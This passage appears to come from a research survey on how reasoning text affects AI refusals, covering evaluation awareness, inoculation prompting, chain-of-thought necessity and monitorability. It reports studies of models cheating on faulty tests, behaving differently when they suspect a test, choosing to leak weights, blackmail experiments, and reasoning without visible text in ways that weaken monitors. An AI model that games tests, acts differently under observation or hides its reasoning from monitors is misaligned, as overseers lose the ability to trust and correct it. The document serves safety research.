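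$$\text{rebound} = \log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{this filler}) - \text{average } \log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{longest fillers})$$

A rebound of 1 means that the word is twice as likely as after the longest fillers. The filler was either coherent text on the same topic, grammatical text with little content, or a restatement of what came before. The table adds up the rebound over the whole range of lengths for four of the models:

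| Model | Same topic | Little content | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Text on the same topic usually produced the most rebound and restatement usually produced the least, but Qwen3-14B and a few other models didn't follow this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in much of the research on refusal, showed almost no rebound.

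Mann and colleagues write that longer filler strengthens rebound, but their detailed figures suggest that rebound mostly fades as filler gets longer. Wherever rebound appeared, it had halved within the shortest quarter of the filler lengths tested. The lengths went up in powers of two, so this may have taken only a few tokens. In people, extra mental load is supposed to make rebound worse.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The rebound scores compare a moment soon after the instruction with one long after it, so they can't show that the prohibition made the word more likely than it would otherwise have been. Models often repeat words that have just appeared, and "Do mention sheep" might produce a similar curve.

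To look for a mechanism, Mann and colleagues disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15–20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the first eight layers tended to suppress the forbidden word. The heads that suppressed it most were around layers 8–13, and those that amplified it most were around layers 12–17. The amplifying heads might respond to the prohibition, or they might raise the probability of any recent word. Repeating the test with a word that the prompt mentions but doesn't forbid would help to distinguish these two explanations.

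### Comparing the same question with and without the ban

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used a better baseline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave one-word answers to 2,500 questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with and without an instruction like "Do not use the word 'Paris'". Rana calculated the probability of the forbidden word without the instruction ($P_0$) and with it ($P_1$), and counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer with the instruction contained the word.

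Bans failed most often when the word was the natural answer. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when $P_0$ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The effect of the ban differed sharply between successes and failures:

| Probability without the ban | Outcome | Prompts | Average change under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | Success | 465 | −0.90 |
| At least 0.8 | Failure | 438 | −0.19 |
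| Below 0.2 | Success | 942 | −0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Failure | 62 | +0.41 |

Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a prompt can only count as a failure if the word remains likely. Averaging over successes and failures together avoids that problem. For words the model was very likely to use, the ban lowered the probability by about 0.56 on average. For words it was unlikely to use, the average change was close to zero, because a large increase on a few prompts, where the ban led the model to use the word, cancelled out a tiny decrease on the rest.

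Naming the word raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about one prompt in six overall. The ban failed on 41% of those prompts, compared with 22% of the others. So priming is a risk, but most failures had another cause. In 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability noticeably but not enough, and in the remaining 33% it made little difference.

The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Knowing that a prompt shows this pattern would therefore lower its estimated chance of failure only from 25% to 24%. The first version of Rana's paper hadn't measured the rate in successes. A similar comparison undercuts the finding that office agents usually write down a rule before they break it, since agents that stopped cited one about as often.

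The hidden states in the last layers were more informative. Rana replaced them, one layer at a time, with states from the run without the ban. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. In those failures, the ban had made the word more likely. However, the sample for this test contained a larger share of low-probability prompts than the full set of failures, so it probably exaggerates how common this effect is.

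Rana suggests leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction, for instance by banning all city names instead of "Paris", but didn't test this. The results also come from a single model.

### From a word to a decision

Refusing is a decision about a whole response, and the forbidden word can appear whether the model refuses or complies. "I can't help you build a bomb" contains "bomb", and so do instructions for building one. If a model writes "this is a request for a bomb" and the word "bomb" becomes ten times as likely, the model's chance of complying could rise, fall or stay the same.

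In both studies, the prohibition also came from outside the model. A prohibition in the model's own reasoning might have a different effect, particularly if training has taught the model to refuse after writing one.

The closest evidence from reasoning text comes from two openings about identity theft that Yamaguchi and colleagues tried. Both named the crime, yet one led to refusal and the other to compliance, so naming it can't explain the difference. But they didn't test a matching opening that left the crime out, so the experiment can't rule out a smaller effect of naming it.

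Token probabilities can be a poor guide to actions even when the tokens stand for actions. In one scenario from *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a model had to decide whether to send confidential model weights to an outsider. When it answered with a letter, the harmful option had a probability below 0.001 in all ten versions of the prompt. When it described its next step in words, it chose the harmful action in all ten samples, and did so again when it acted through a tool. A small change in the probability of a single word is even weaker evidence of what a model will do.

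A few studies come closer to testing decisions. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements about ethical dilemmas, such as "They should do X" and "They should not do X." Four small open models agreed with the "should" statements 24% of the time and disagreed with the "should not" statements 77% of the time. The study's scoring treats both responses as support for the action, so support appears to triple when "not" is added. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports a similar result and describes open models as effectively endorsing robbery because they disagreed with "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time.

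The small models disagreed with "should" statements 76% of the time and with "should not" statements 77% of the time, so they may have missed the "not" and objected to whatever action the sentence named. If so, naming a bad action made them disapprove of it, which is a less alarming result. Elkins and Chun also found that their yes-or-no measure overstated endorsement by 38% compared with human coding, and they note that they didn't test whether models obey prohibitions.

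Evidence from agents also suggests that naming a danger can discourage action. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) compared an explicit risk warning about a litigation hold, a legal duty to preserve documents, with a plain statement of the facts about it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back from the critical action in all seven cases with the warning and in none with the plain statement. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the plain statement, and Gemini 3 Flash 43% and 14%, though with seven cases these two differences could be due to chance.

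Mentioning something can also encourage an agent to pursue it. *Invitations to Search* (2026) found that coding agents looked for backdoors more often when they were told that something was hidden. But phrases like "find the flag" are instructions to search, so the agents may just have been following them.

None of these studies tests whether naming a harm in a model's own reasoning makes the model more likely to comply. Ri and colleagues found that general safety reminders didn't make Qwen3-8B or Olmo-3-7B-Think more likely to comply with harmful requests, but a reminder that names the specific harm might have a different effect.

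*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and its design would suit this question. One condition keeps the failed call in the agent's record, another adds an instruction not to repeat it, and a third replaces the call with a description of what went wrong, which keeps the lesson without the exact words. To study refusal, researchers could resample a sentence in the model's reasoning, such as "this would help someone build a bomb", and compare continuations that name the bomb, continuations that say only that the request is dangerous, and continuations that raise no concern. If naming the harm primes the model to comply, it should comply more often in the first group than in the second.

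### Asking for bad behaviour during training

In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it afterwards. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025 in papers with the same main title. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a model trained on Spanish answers written in capital letters. If every training example includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers in English once the instruction is removed, but still often uses capitals.

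The researchers also applied inoculation prompting to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this, as long as the sentence was left out after training. For insecure code, a prompt telling the model that its code often has subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that prompts describing the behaviour worked better than placebos.

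Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, come closest to separating the effect of mentioning cheating from the effect of permitting it. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating. Every prompt described possible cheats, and in some runs the prompts also included a statement that cheating was acceptable in this case. Models learned to cheat either way. Those trained without the statement became more misaligned in general, while those trained with it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from the statement in its own replication.

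So the framing of a mention can matter more than the mention itself. But this is an effect of training. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. For a single token with probability $p$, the standard training loss pushes up the token's score in proportion to

$$1 - p$$

If the prompt raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The model's weights change less, and its behaviour without the prompt also changes less.

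Inoculation prompting works through training, which changes the model's weights. Within a single response the weights don't change, and the same prompt makes the bad behaviour more likely. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it best after training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The method is therefore not evidence that a model becomes less likely to do something by writing about it first.

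Some of the benefit may also depend little on the prompt's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey, sometimes suppressed behaviours too. A model can learn to behave a certain way only when a particular sentence is present, whatever the sentence means. Riché and Warncke still think inoculation has an effect of its own when it works well.

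That kind of learned link can make a prohibition encourage the behavior it forbids. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to answer as Hitler when a question used a special format, and added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, even when the question used that format, but they nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. They also did so at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

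Here a prohibition changed the model's whole response, and mentioning the behaviour had more effect than forbidding it. But training had linked the behaviour to those words, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" could also trigger it, so the effect didn't depend on a prohibition. The results also varied widely between training runs. In a separate experiment where GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, a prompt with the opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment.

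Training could create a similar link between mentioning a rule in reasoning text and breaking it. The models that Khursheed and colleagues rewarded for harmful answers usually argued about their rules before giving a harmful answer. After enough of this training, mentioning a rule might have become a cue to break it, which would help explain why prefilled reminders had so little effect. Comparing the effect of a reminder with that of an unrelated sentence of the same length, before and after the training, would show whether this happened.

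## Whether writing that a request may be a test changes refusals

Reasoning models sometimes write that a request looks like a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. If writing this makes a model more likely to refuse, safety tests will overstate how often it refuses in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

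Researchers have studied the effect of this remark more closely than that of most other sentences in reasoning text, but their results conflict.

### Inserting and removing the remark

In May 2026, one group of researchers reported almost no effect in eight open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering harmful requests, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political statements. They compared answers with and without the remark in three ways:

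| Comparison | With the remark | Without the remark | Largest effect (ω) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural occurrence | Runs in which the model wrote it | Other runs of the same prompt | 0.31 |
| Insertion a third of the way in | Reasoning with an added remark about a test | The same reasoning with an added remark about the model's own thinking | 0.06 |
| Removal | Text resampled from just after the remark | Text resampled from just before it until no remark appeared | 0.12 |

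The measure ω compares two distributions of answers. If $q_i$ is the share of answers in category $i$ without the remark and $p_i$ is the share with it, then

$$\omega = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}}$$

By convention, an ω of 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. For a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50%, an ω of 0.06 means a shift to 53%, and 0.12 a shift to 56%. ω gives more weight to changes in rare answers, so the natural comparison could reach 0.31 even though none of its shifts exceeded 3.7 percentage points.

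The remark had more effect when inserted at the very start of the reasoning. On political statements, it moved answers 11.3 points towards taking no position (ω = 0.27), compared with an effect of only 0.01 when inserted a third of the way in. The researchers suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. The small effect of later insertions fits this, but the result at the start shows that the remark can change an answer before the model has settled on one. Jeung and colleagues' safety phrase also had more effect at the start of the reasoning than at the end.

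The removal test has its own weakness. Models often wrote the remark again after the researchers cut it, and many texts still contained one after 20 attempts to remove it. The texts that lost the remark may therefore come from prompts on which the model was less likely to suspect a test.

The models also differed in ways that the pooled results don't show. On harmful requests, Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect, and ω was below 0.08 in every other model. On political statements, GPT-OSS-120B shifted 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while the other models that shifted became noncommittal. These changes partly cancel out in the average.

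The researchers point out a more basic limit, which is that the models rarely gave unsafe or misaligned answers in the first place. Suppose a model answers unsafely 2% of the time and the remark prevents every one of those answers. The effect would still be only

$$\omega = \sqrt{\frac{0.02^2}{0.02} + \frac{0.02^2}{0.98}} \approx 0.14$$

The natural comparison could miss larger changes too, because it used only the most common answer in each group of runs. If a model refused 60% of the time without the remark and 90% with it, the most common answer would be a refusal in both groups.

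### Evidence that the remark inflates safety scores

Aranguri and Bloom reached the opposite conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, published the same month by the interpretability company Goodfire. They sampled open models on about 19 safety benchmarks. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a follow-up that used the same judge, 3–6% of runs contained a remark that the request might be a test, and those runs refused harmful requests 3–18 percentage points more often.

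According to the follow-up, comparing runs across prompts can exaggerate the effect, because the prompts that look most like tests also tend to be ones that models refuse anyway. Suppose a model writes the remark in 10% of runs on a blatantly harmful prompt, which it refuses 95% of the time, and in 1% of runs on a milder prompt, which it refuses 60% of the time. Even if the remark has no effect, runs with it will end in refusal 92% of the time and runs without it 77% of the time. That 15-point gap would fall within the range that Aranguri and Bloom found.

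To avoid this problem, the follow-up compared runs of the same prompt on FORTRESS, a benchmark of adversarial requests, using versions of OLMo 3 saved during training. The gap in refusal varied widely between versions and seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but not steadily.

Aranguri and Bloom also tested the effect by manipulating the reasoning text, though only for Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites this test as a case in which refusal fell. Kimi K2.5 was also one of the eight models in the study that found almost no effect, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

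The benchmark might explain the difference in results. FORTRESS has more realistic and detailed requests than the other benchmarks in the follow-up, and a model may be less sure whether to refuse them. The two groups' edits to the text may also have differed in strength. Running the insertion and removal tests on FORTRESS, using only prompts that a model refuses some of the time, would help separate these explanations.

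If a model rarely writes that a request may be a test, doing so would barely change its benchmark score, even if the effect on refusals is real. If 6% of runs contain the remark and it raises refusal by 18 points in those runs, the overall refusal rate rises by about one point. If 96% of runs contained it, the same effect would raise the overall rate by about 17 points.

### What the model thinks the test measures

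Reasoning text that mentions a test may refer to different kinds of test. Readers of the follow-up discuss one OLMo text that raises the possibility that the user is "testing the AI's boundaries", which could describe an ordinary user trying a jailbreak. Another raises the possibility of a test but treats it as irrelevant, because even then "the policy is to refuse and educate".

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts a model's remarks about being tested by the kind of test they describe. Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark than after the second. The researchers then prefilled remarks into runs that had none, and 10 of 11 prefills moved compliance in the direction they had predicted.

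If the two kinds of remark have opposite effects, a study that pools them could find no average effect. The eight-model study inserted a small set of general sentences meant to suit all four benchmarks, so it may have missed effects that depend on more specific remarks.

However, a sentence about testing "my ability to follow instructions" also mentions following instructions, and that mention might lead the model to comply whether or not it believes it is being tested. Comparing this sentence with one that mentions following instructions but not a test would show how much the suspicion of being tested contributes.

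Agents also seem to respond to what they are told a test measures. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's objective shifted the rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

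All six models did worse in these evaluations than in comparable real use, so the tests understated their safety. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong objective. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that models that suspect a test can also comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences.

Newer models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a line at the start of the prompt telling models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Because models also learned from this line what the benchmark measures, the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial environment,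 and a line in the prompt may affect a model differently from a remark it writes itself.

There is some evidence that a model's own test-aware reasoning also affects bad behaviour other than compliance. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing this reasoning increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found an effect in the same direction.

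### Suspicion that the model doesn't write down

A model may represent a prompt as a test whether or not it writes this in its reasoning. That representation could affect both whether the model writes that the prompt may be a test and whether it refuses, so the two would occur together even if the written remark had no effect on the refusal.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open models' hidden states with their written remarks that a request may be a test. Linear probes on the hidden states distinguished test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. But the correlation between a probe's score and a judge's rating of the remark was below 0.19. Still, adding the probe's direction to the hidden states made some models write more of these remarks.

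The low correlation is partly a result of how rare the remarks were. Even in the model that wrote them most, they appeared in only 6.1% of responses. If a share $f$ of responses contains a remark, a probe that ranked all of those responses above the rest would have a rank correlation of

$$\sqrt{3f(1-f)}$$

or about 0.41 when $f$ is 0.061. A value of 0.19 is therefore less weak than it looks, although four of the six models did no better than a random direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) similarly found that different measures of evaluation awareness barely move together, so studies that appear to disagree may be measuring different things.

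In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, six models refused test prompts 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often than prompts resembling real use. Whether a prompt was labelled as a test predicted these differences more reliably than whether the model wrote that it might be one. But the models may have refused test prompts more often because those prompts contained more harmful requests.

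Feng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of writing that a request may be a test from the effect of the hidden states behind that remark. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, they looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning text. They then held those neurons at their average value from the sentences that didn't mention a test while the model read the prompt, reasoned and answered.

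Holding 1,000 neurons fixed made the remark significantly less common on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, but the model still refused at close to its usual rate. Holding more neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate further, even though the remark had already almost disappeared. These results are hard to explain if the remark was causing the refusals.

The refusal rate also fell on questions where the model did not write that the request might be a test, either with or without the intervention. On such questions from SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding 30,000 randomly chosen neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5%.

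One possible reason is that the same neurons also push the model towards refusal directly. To test this, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but left unchanged the part of each layer's output that lay along the refusal direction. The remark stayed rare, but some of the refusals came back. Using this comparison on SorryBench, Feng and colleagues divided the fall in refusal into three parts:

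| Source of the fall in refusal | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of the written remark | 4–10% |
| Direct change along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unwritten suspicion and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper limit because the intervention also changed the hidden states in runs that had contained the remark. The uncertainty range for this share includes zero.

Feng and colleagues' results show that most of the link between suspicion and refusal in QwQ-32B doesn't go through the remark, but the remark could still matter in the runs that contain it. Suppose 13% of runs contained it and overall refusal fell by 10 points. The remark's 4–10% share of that fall would be 0.4 to 1 point. Since all of that would come from the 13% of runs with the remark, it would mean a fall of about 3 to 8 points in those runs, a range that overlaps with the gap Aranguri and Bloom found.

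Their results also make steering experiments harder to interpret, because a vector that steers away from test awareness may reduce refusal directly. A cleaner experiment would start from the same prefix and compare what the model does after writing that the request may be a test with what it does after writing another sentence that was about equally likely. This seems feasible, since Aranguri, in *logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, measured how likely Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B were to write such a remark even when they didn't write one.

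### Models trained to behave differently in tests

Some researchers train models to behave differently in tests, so they know in advance which behavior to look for. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code takes) more often when a coding task looked like a test. They then resampled the models' reasoning until a detector found no remark about testing.

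The models still used more type hints in test-like tasks than in ordinary ones, by 7.0 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Probes trained on non-coding tasks could still partly distinguish the two settings using the models' hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. A model can therefore react to a test without writing about it, at least after training that rewards the reaction.

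A similar project at AISI, *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, found that such models normally wrote down nearly all of their awareness. When they no longer did, the test behaviour still appeared about half the time. This suggests the written remark contributes to the behaviour but is not necessary for it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that awareness could change behaviour without a matching amount of written text, and that writing it down strengthened the change.

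How much it matters that a model writes about being tested may depend on how it learned to behave differently in tests. In another experiment, researchers trained two models that behaved differently in tests to stop mentioning tests in their reasoning. One stopped adding type hints in tests, but the other kept flattering users in tests. The researchers think this is because the second model had learned to react to tests even with its reasoning turned off, so its behaviour didn't depend on the text. They don't know which of the two is closer to a model that picks up such behaviour in ordinary training.

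## How task difficulty and training change the text's influence

The model that kept flattering users in tests apparently didn't need its reasoning text to do so. More generally, reasoning text should matter less for anything a model can do without it. A model that can immediately add two small numbers gains little from writing out the steps, but it may need them to add a hundred numbers. Theoretical work on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, explains which tasks need written steps.

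### Why some tasks need written steps

A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's hidden state using the output of the layer below, at that position and earlier ones. A result from layer 20 can therefore feed into layer 21 at a later position, but never into layer 5. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, information can return to the first layer only as a written token that the model reads back in.

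A model with 60 layers can do about 60 rounds of computation in a row before it writes a token. A longer prompt adds work to each round without adding rounds. The model runs through its layers again for each token it writes, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to about 60,000 rounds.

Suppose five cards lie in the order A B C D E, and a model has to follow a list of swaps:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
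|---|---|
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | E B C D A |

If the model writes down the order after each swap, it only needs the latest order and the next instruction. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which would take ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no cleverer method avoids this, so for every model, some lists of swaps are too long to handle without writing.

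Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a harder version, in which each step could rearrange all five items. Some models learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write every intermediate result first. A third group received the same intermediate results as training targets but couldn't read them back as input. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether writing the steps helps only by providing more training data.

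Only the models that wrote out their steps solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Shallow models in the third group did well on inputs of moderate length when the task was to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, which a transformer can do in parallel.

The theory also helps explain why Lanham and colleagues found that dots are usually a poor substitute for reasoning. Dots add positions at which the model can compute, but they don't carry any result back to the first layer.

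### How many steps a problem needs

According to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Feng and colleagues had shown that written steps let transformers solve a particular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve otherwise. Merrill and Sabharwal asked the general question of how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps. The answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, $n$:

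| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed set of states can do, such as following the swaps |
| Any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results follow from a more general one. If $t(n)$ is the number of written steps, then

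$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \text{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \text{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side means a transformer can reproduce $t$ steps of a simple computer (a Turing machine) by writing $t$ tokens. The right side means it can't solve problems that require much more memory than the text provides. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for logic circuits. With enough tokens, a transformer can evaluate a circuit one gate at a time, writing each gate's output as a token and reading it back when a later gate uses it.

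In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) treat it as established that writing out steps makes transformers strictly more powerful. However, the theorems describe what a transformer could do with some choice of weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network.

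The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they can't show that a real model needs text for a particular short problem, such as whether to refuse a two-line request. They don't guarantee that people can read the text either, since a transformer could write its intermediate results in any code it had learned.

### The argument from necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by 41 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning might reveal what the model is doing. The model can't succeed at some tasks without writing its reasoning down, and it tends to write its reasoning on other tasks even when it doesn't need to. The paper describes this tendency as useful but unreliable, because a model could lose it without losing any ability.

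"Chain of Thought Monitorability" argues for relying on a model's reasoning text mainly because sufficiently hard tasks force a transformer to use that text as working memory. It also argues that people can normally understand the text, but this doesn't follow from the need for working memory. Readability depends on models having learned from human writing and continuing to use words in roughly the usual way.

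Emmons and colleagues tested the argument in 2025 and found that reasoning was easier to monitor on tasks that required it, according to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). Some of the earlier results fit this finding. Models often leave simple hints out of their reasoning but rarely leave out hints that require computation, and DeepSeek-R1 seemed to settle on its answer early for recall questions but not for graduate-level science questions.

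Anwar and colleagues object that even when a model needs the text to solve a problem, the text may not contain the information a monitor is looking for. The text must contain information about the answer, but a model writing a long program might work out the whole algorithm in its reasoning without mentioning that it also built in a flaw. Korbak and colleagues accept this limit and add that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

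The evidence on difficulty is also mixed. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, as one would expect if models write more when they need to. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that harder tasks consistently scored lower on monitorability. Both findings could be right if harder tasks force a model to put more of its work into the text but also make that work harder for a monitor to follow.

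### Whether refusing needs any text

Models don't seem to need reasoning text to refuse a plainly harmful request. The chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied refused without writing any, and the distilled models refused almost every harmful request when Jeung and colleagues made them answer immediately. When a reasoning model writes that a nerve agent recipe is dangerous and then refuses, it probably would have refused without writing that.

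Ri and colleagues found that most of a model's reasoning about a request rarely changed whether it refused. Models can usually make that decision without writing any reasoning, so the finding gives little reason to think that the text is equally unimportant when a model plans a long task or solves a hard problem.

Even when a model could do a task without its reasoning text, changing that text can have a large effect on what it does. The distilled models' ordinary reasoning, for example, often led them to comply.

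For someone monitoring a model, the main consequence is that reasoning with no mention of harm isn't reassuring. If a model can decide to help with a crime without writing about the decision, its reasoning may not include a statement that the request is harmful or an excuse for helping.

A model can probably decide immediately whether to help with a complicated cyberattack, but it may have to write a good deal to plan one. If so, a monitor would do better to look for a plan than for a statement of intent. The blackmail experiments also suggest this, since sentences that laid out a plan affected the outcome more than sentences about self-preservation did.

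Some refusals may also require reasoning text. The harm in a request might become clear only after several steps of working, for example if someone has rewritten the request as a mathematics problem or divided it into small tasks that each look harmless. Researchers could test this with requests whose harm takes one, five or twenty steps to uncover. If the necessity argument applies to refusal, turning reasoning off should have little effect on refusals of one-step requests and a larger effect as the number of steps grows. The test would also need matching harmless requests, because reasoning could make a model refuse complicated requests more often whether or not they are harmful.

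### Answering harder problems without text

As models improve, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this by having models solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty for people and don't translate directly into a number of computational steps.

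This is consistent with the theory. A fixed number of layers limits how much a model can compute without writing text, but a model may be far from that limit, and a better model can do more in each layer. The result makes the necessity argument harder to apply, because researchers can't assume that a task needs written reasoning just because it would take a person half an hour. By comparison, most people could recognise a plainly harmful request in seconds.

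Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied which parts of training affect this ability. They found that models reasoned better without text when the base model, meaning the model before its later training, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For $N$ tokens with predicted probabilities $p_i$, it is

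$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, so this route to reasoning without text is hard to avoid.

Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this in 2025, when researchers were already building models that could pass hidden states back through the network many times before writing anything. In such a model, information can return to an earlier layer without being written as a word, so the main premise of the necessity argument does not hold for it.

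The shift may already be visible in ordinary use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

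Because of these trends, the results of older experiments may not hold for current models. Most of the detailed work on refusal used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from 2025 or earlier. If newer models can do more before they write anything, they may also make more of their decisions at the end of the prompt. But the distilled models show that a model that can decide without text doesn't always do so when text is available, so researchers would have to repeat the resampling experiments on newer models to learn how much the text affects their decisions.

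### How well models control what they write

A model's reasoning might also become less informative because the model can choose what to include. Researchers call this ability controllability and usually measure it by testing whether models follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as writing only in lowercase letters.

In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026), OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their reasoning texts. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised these rates slightly.

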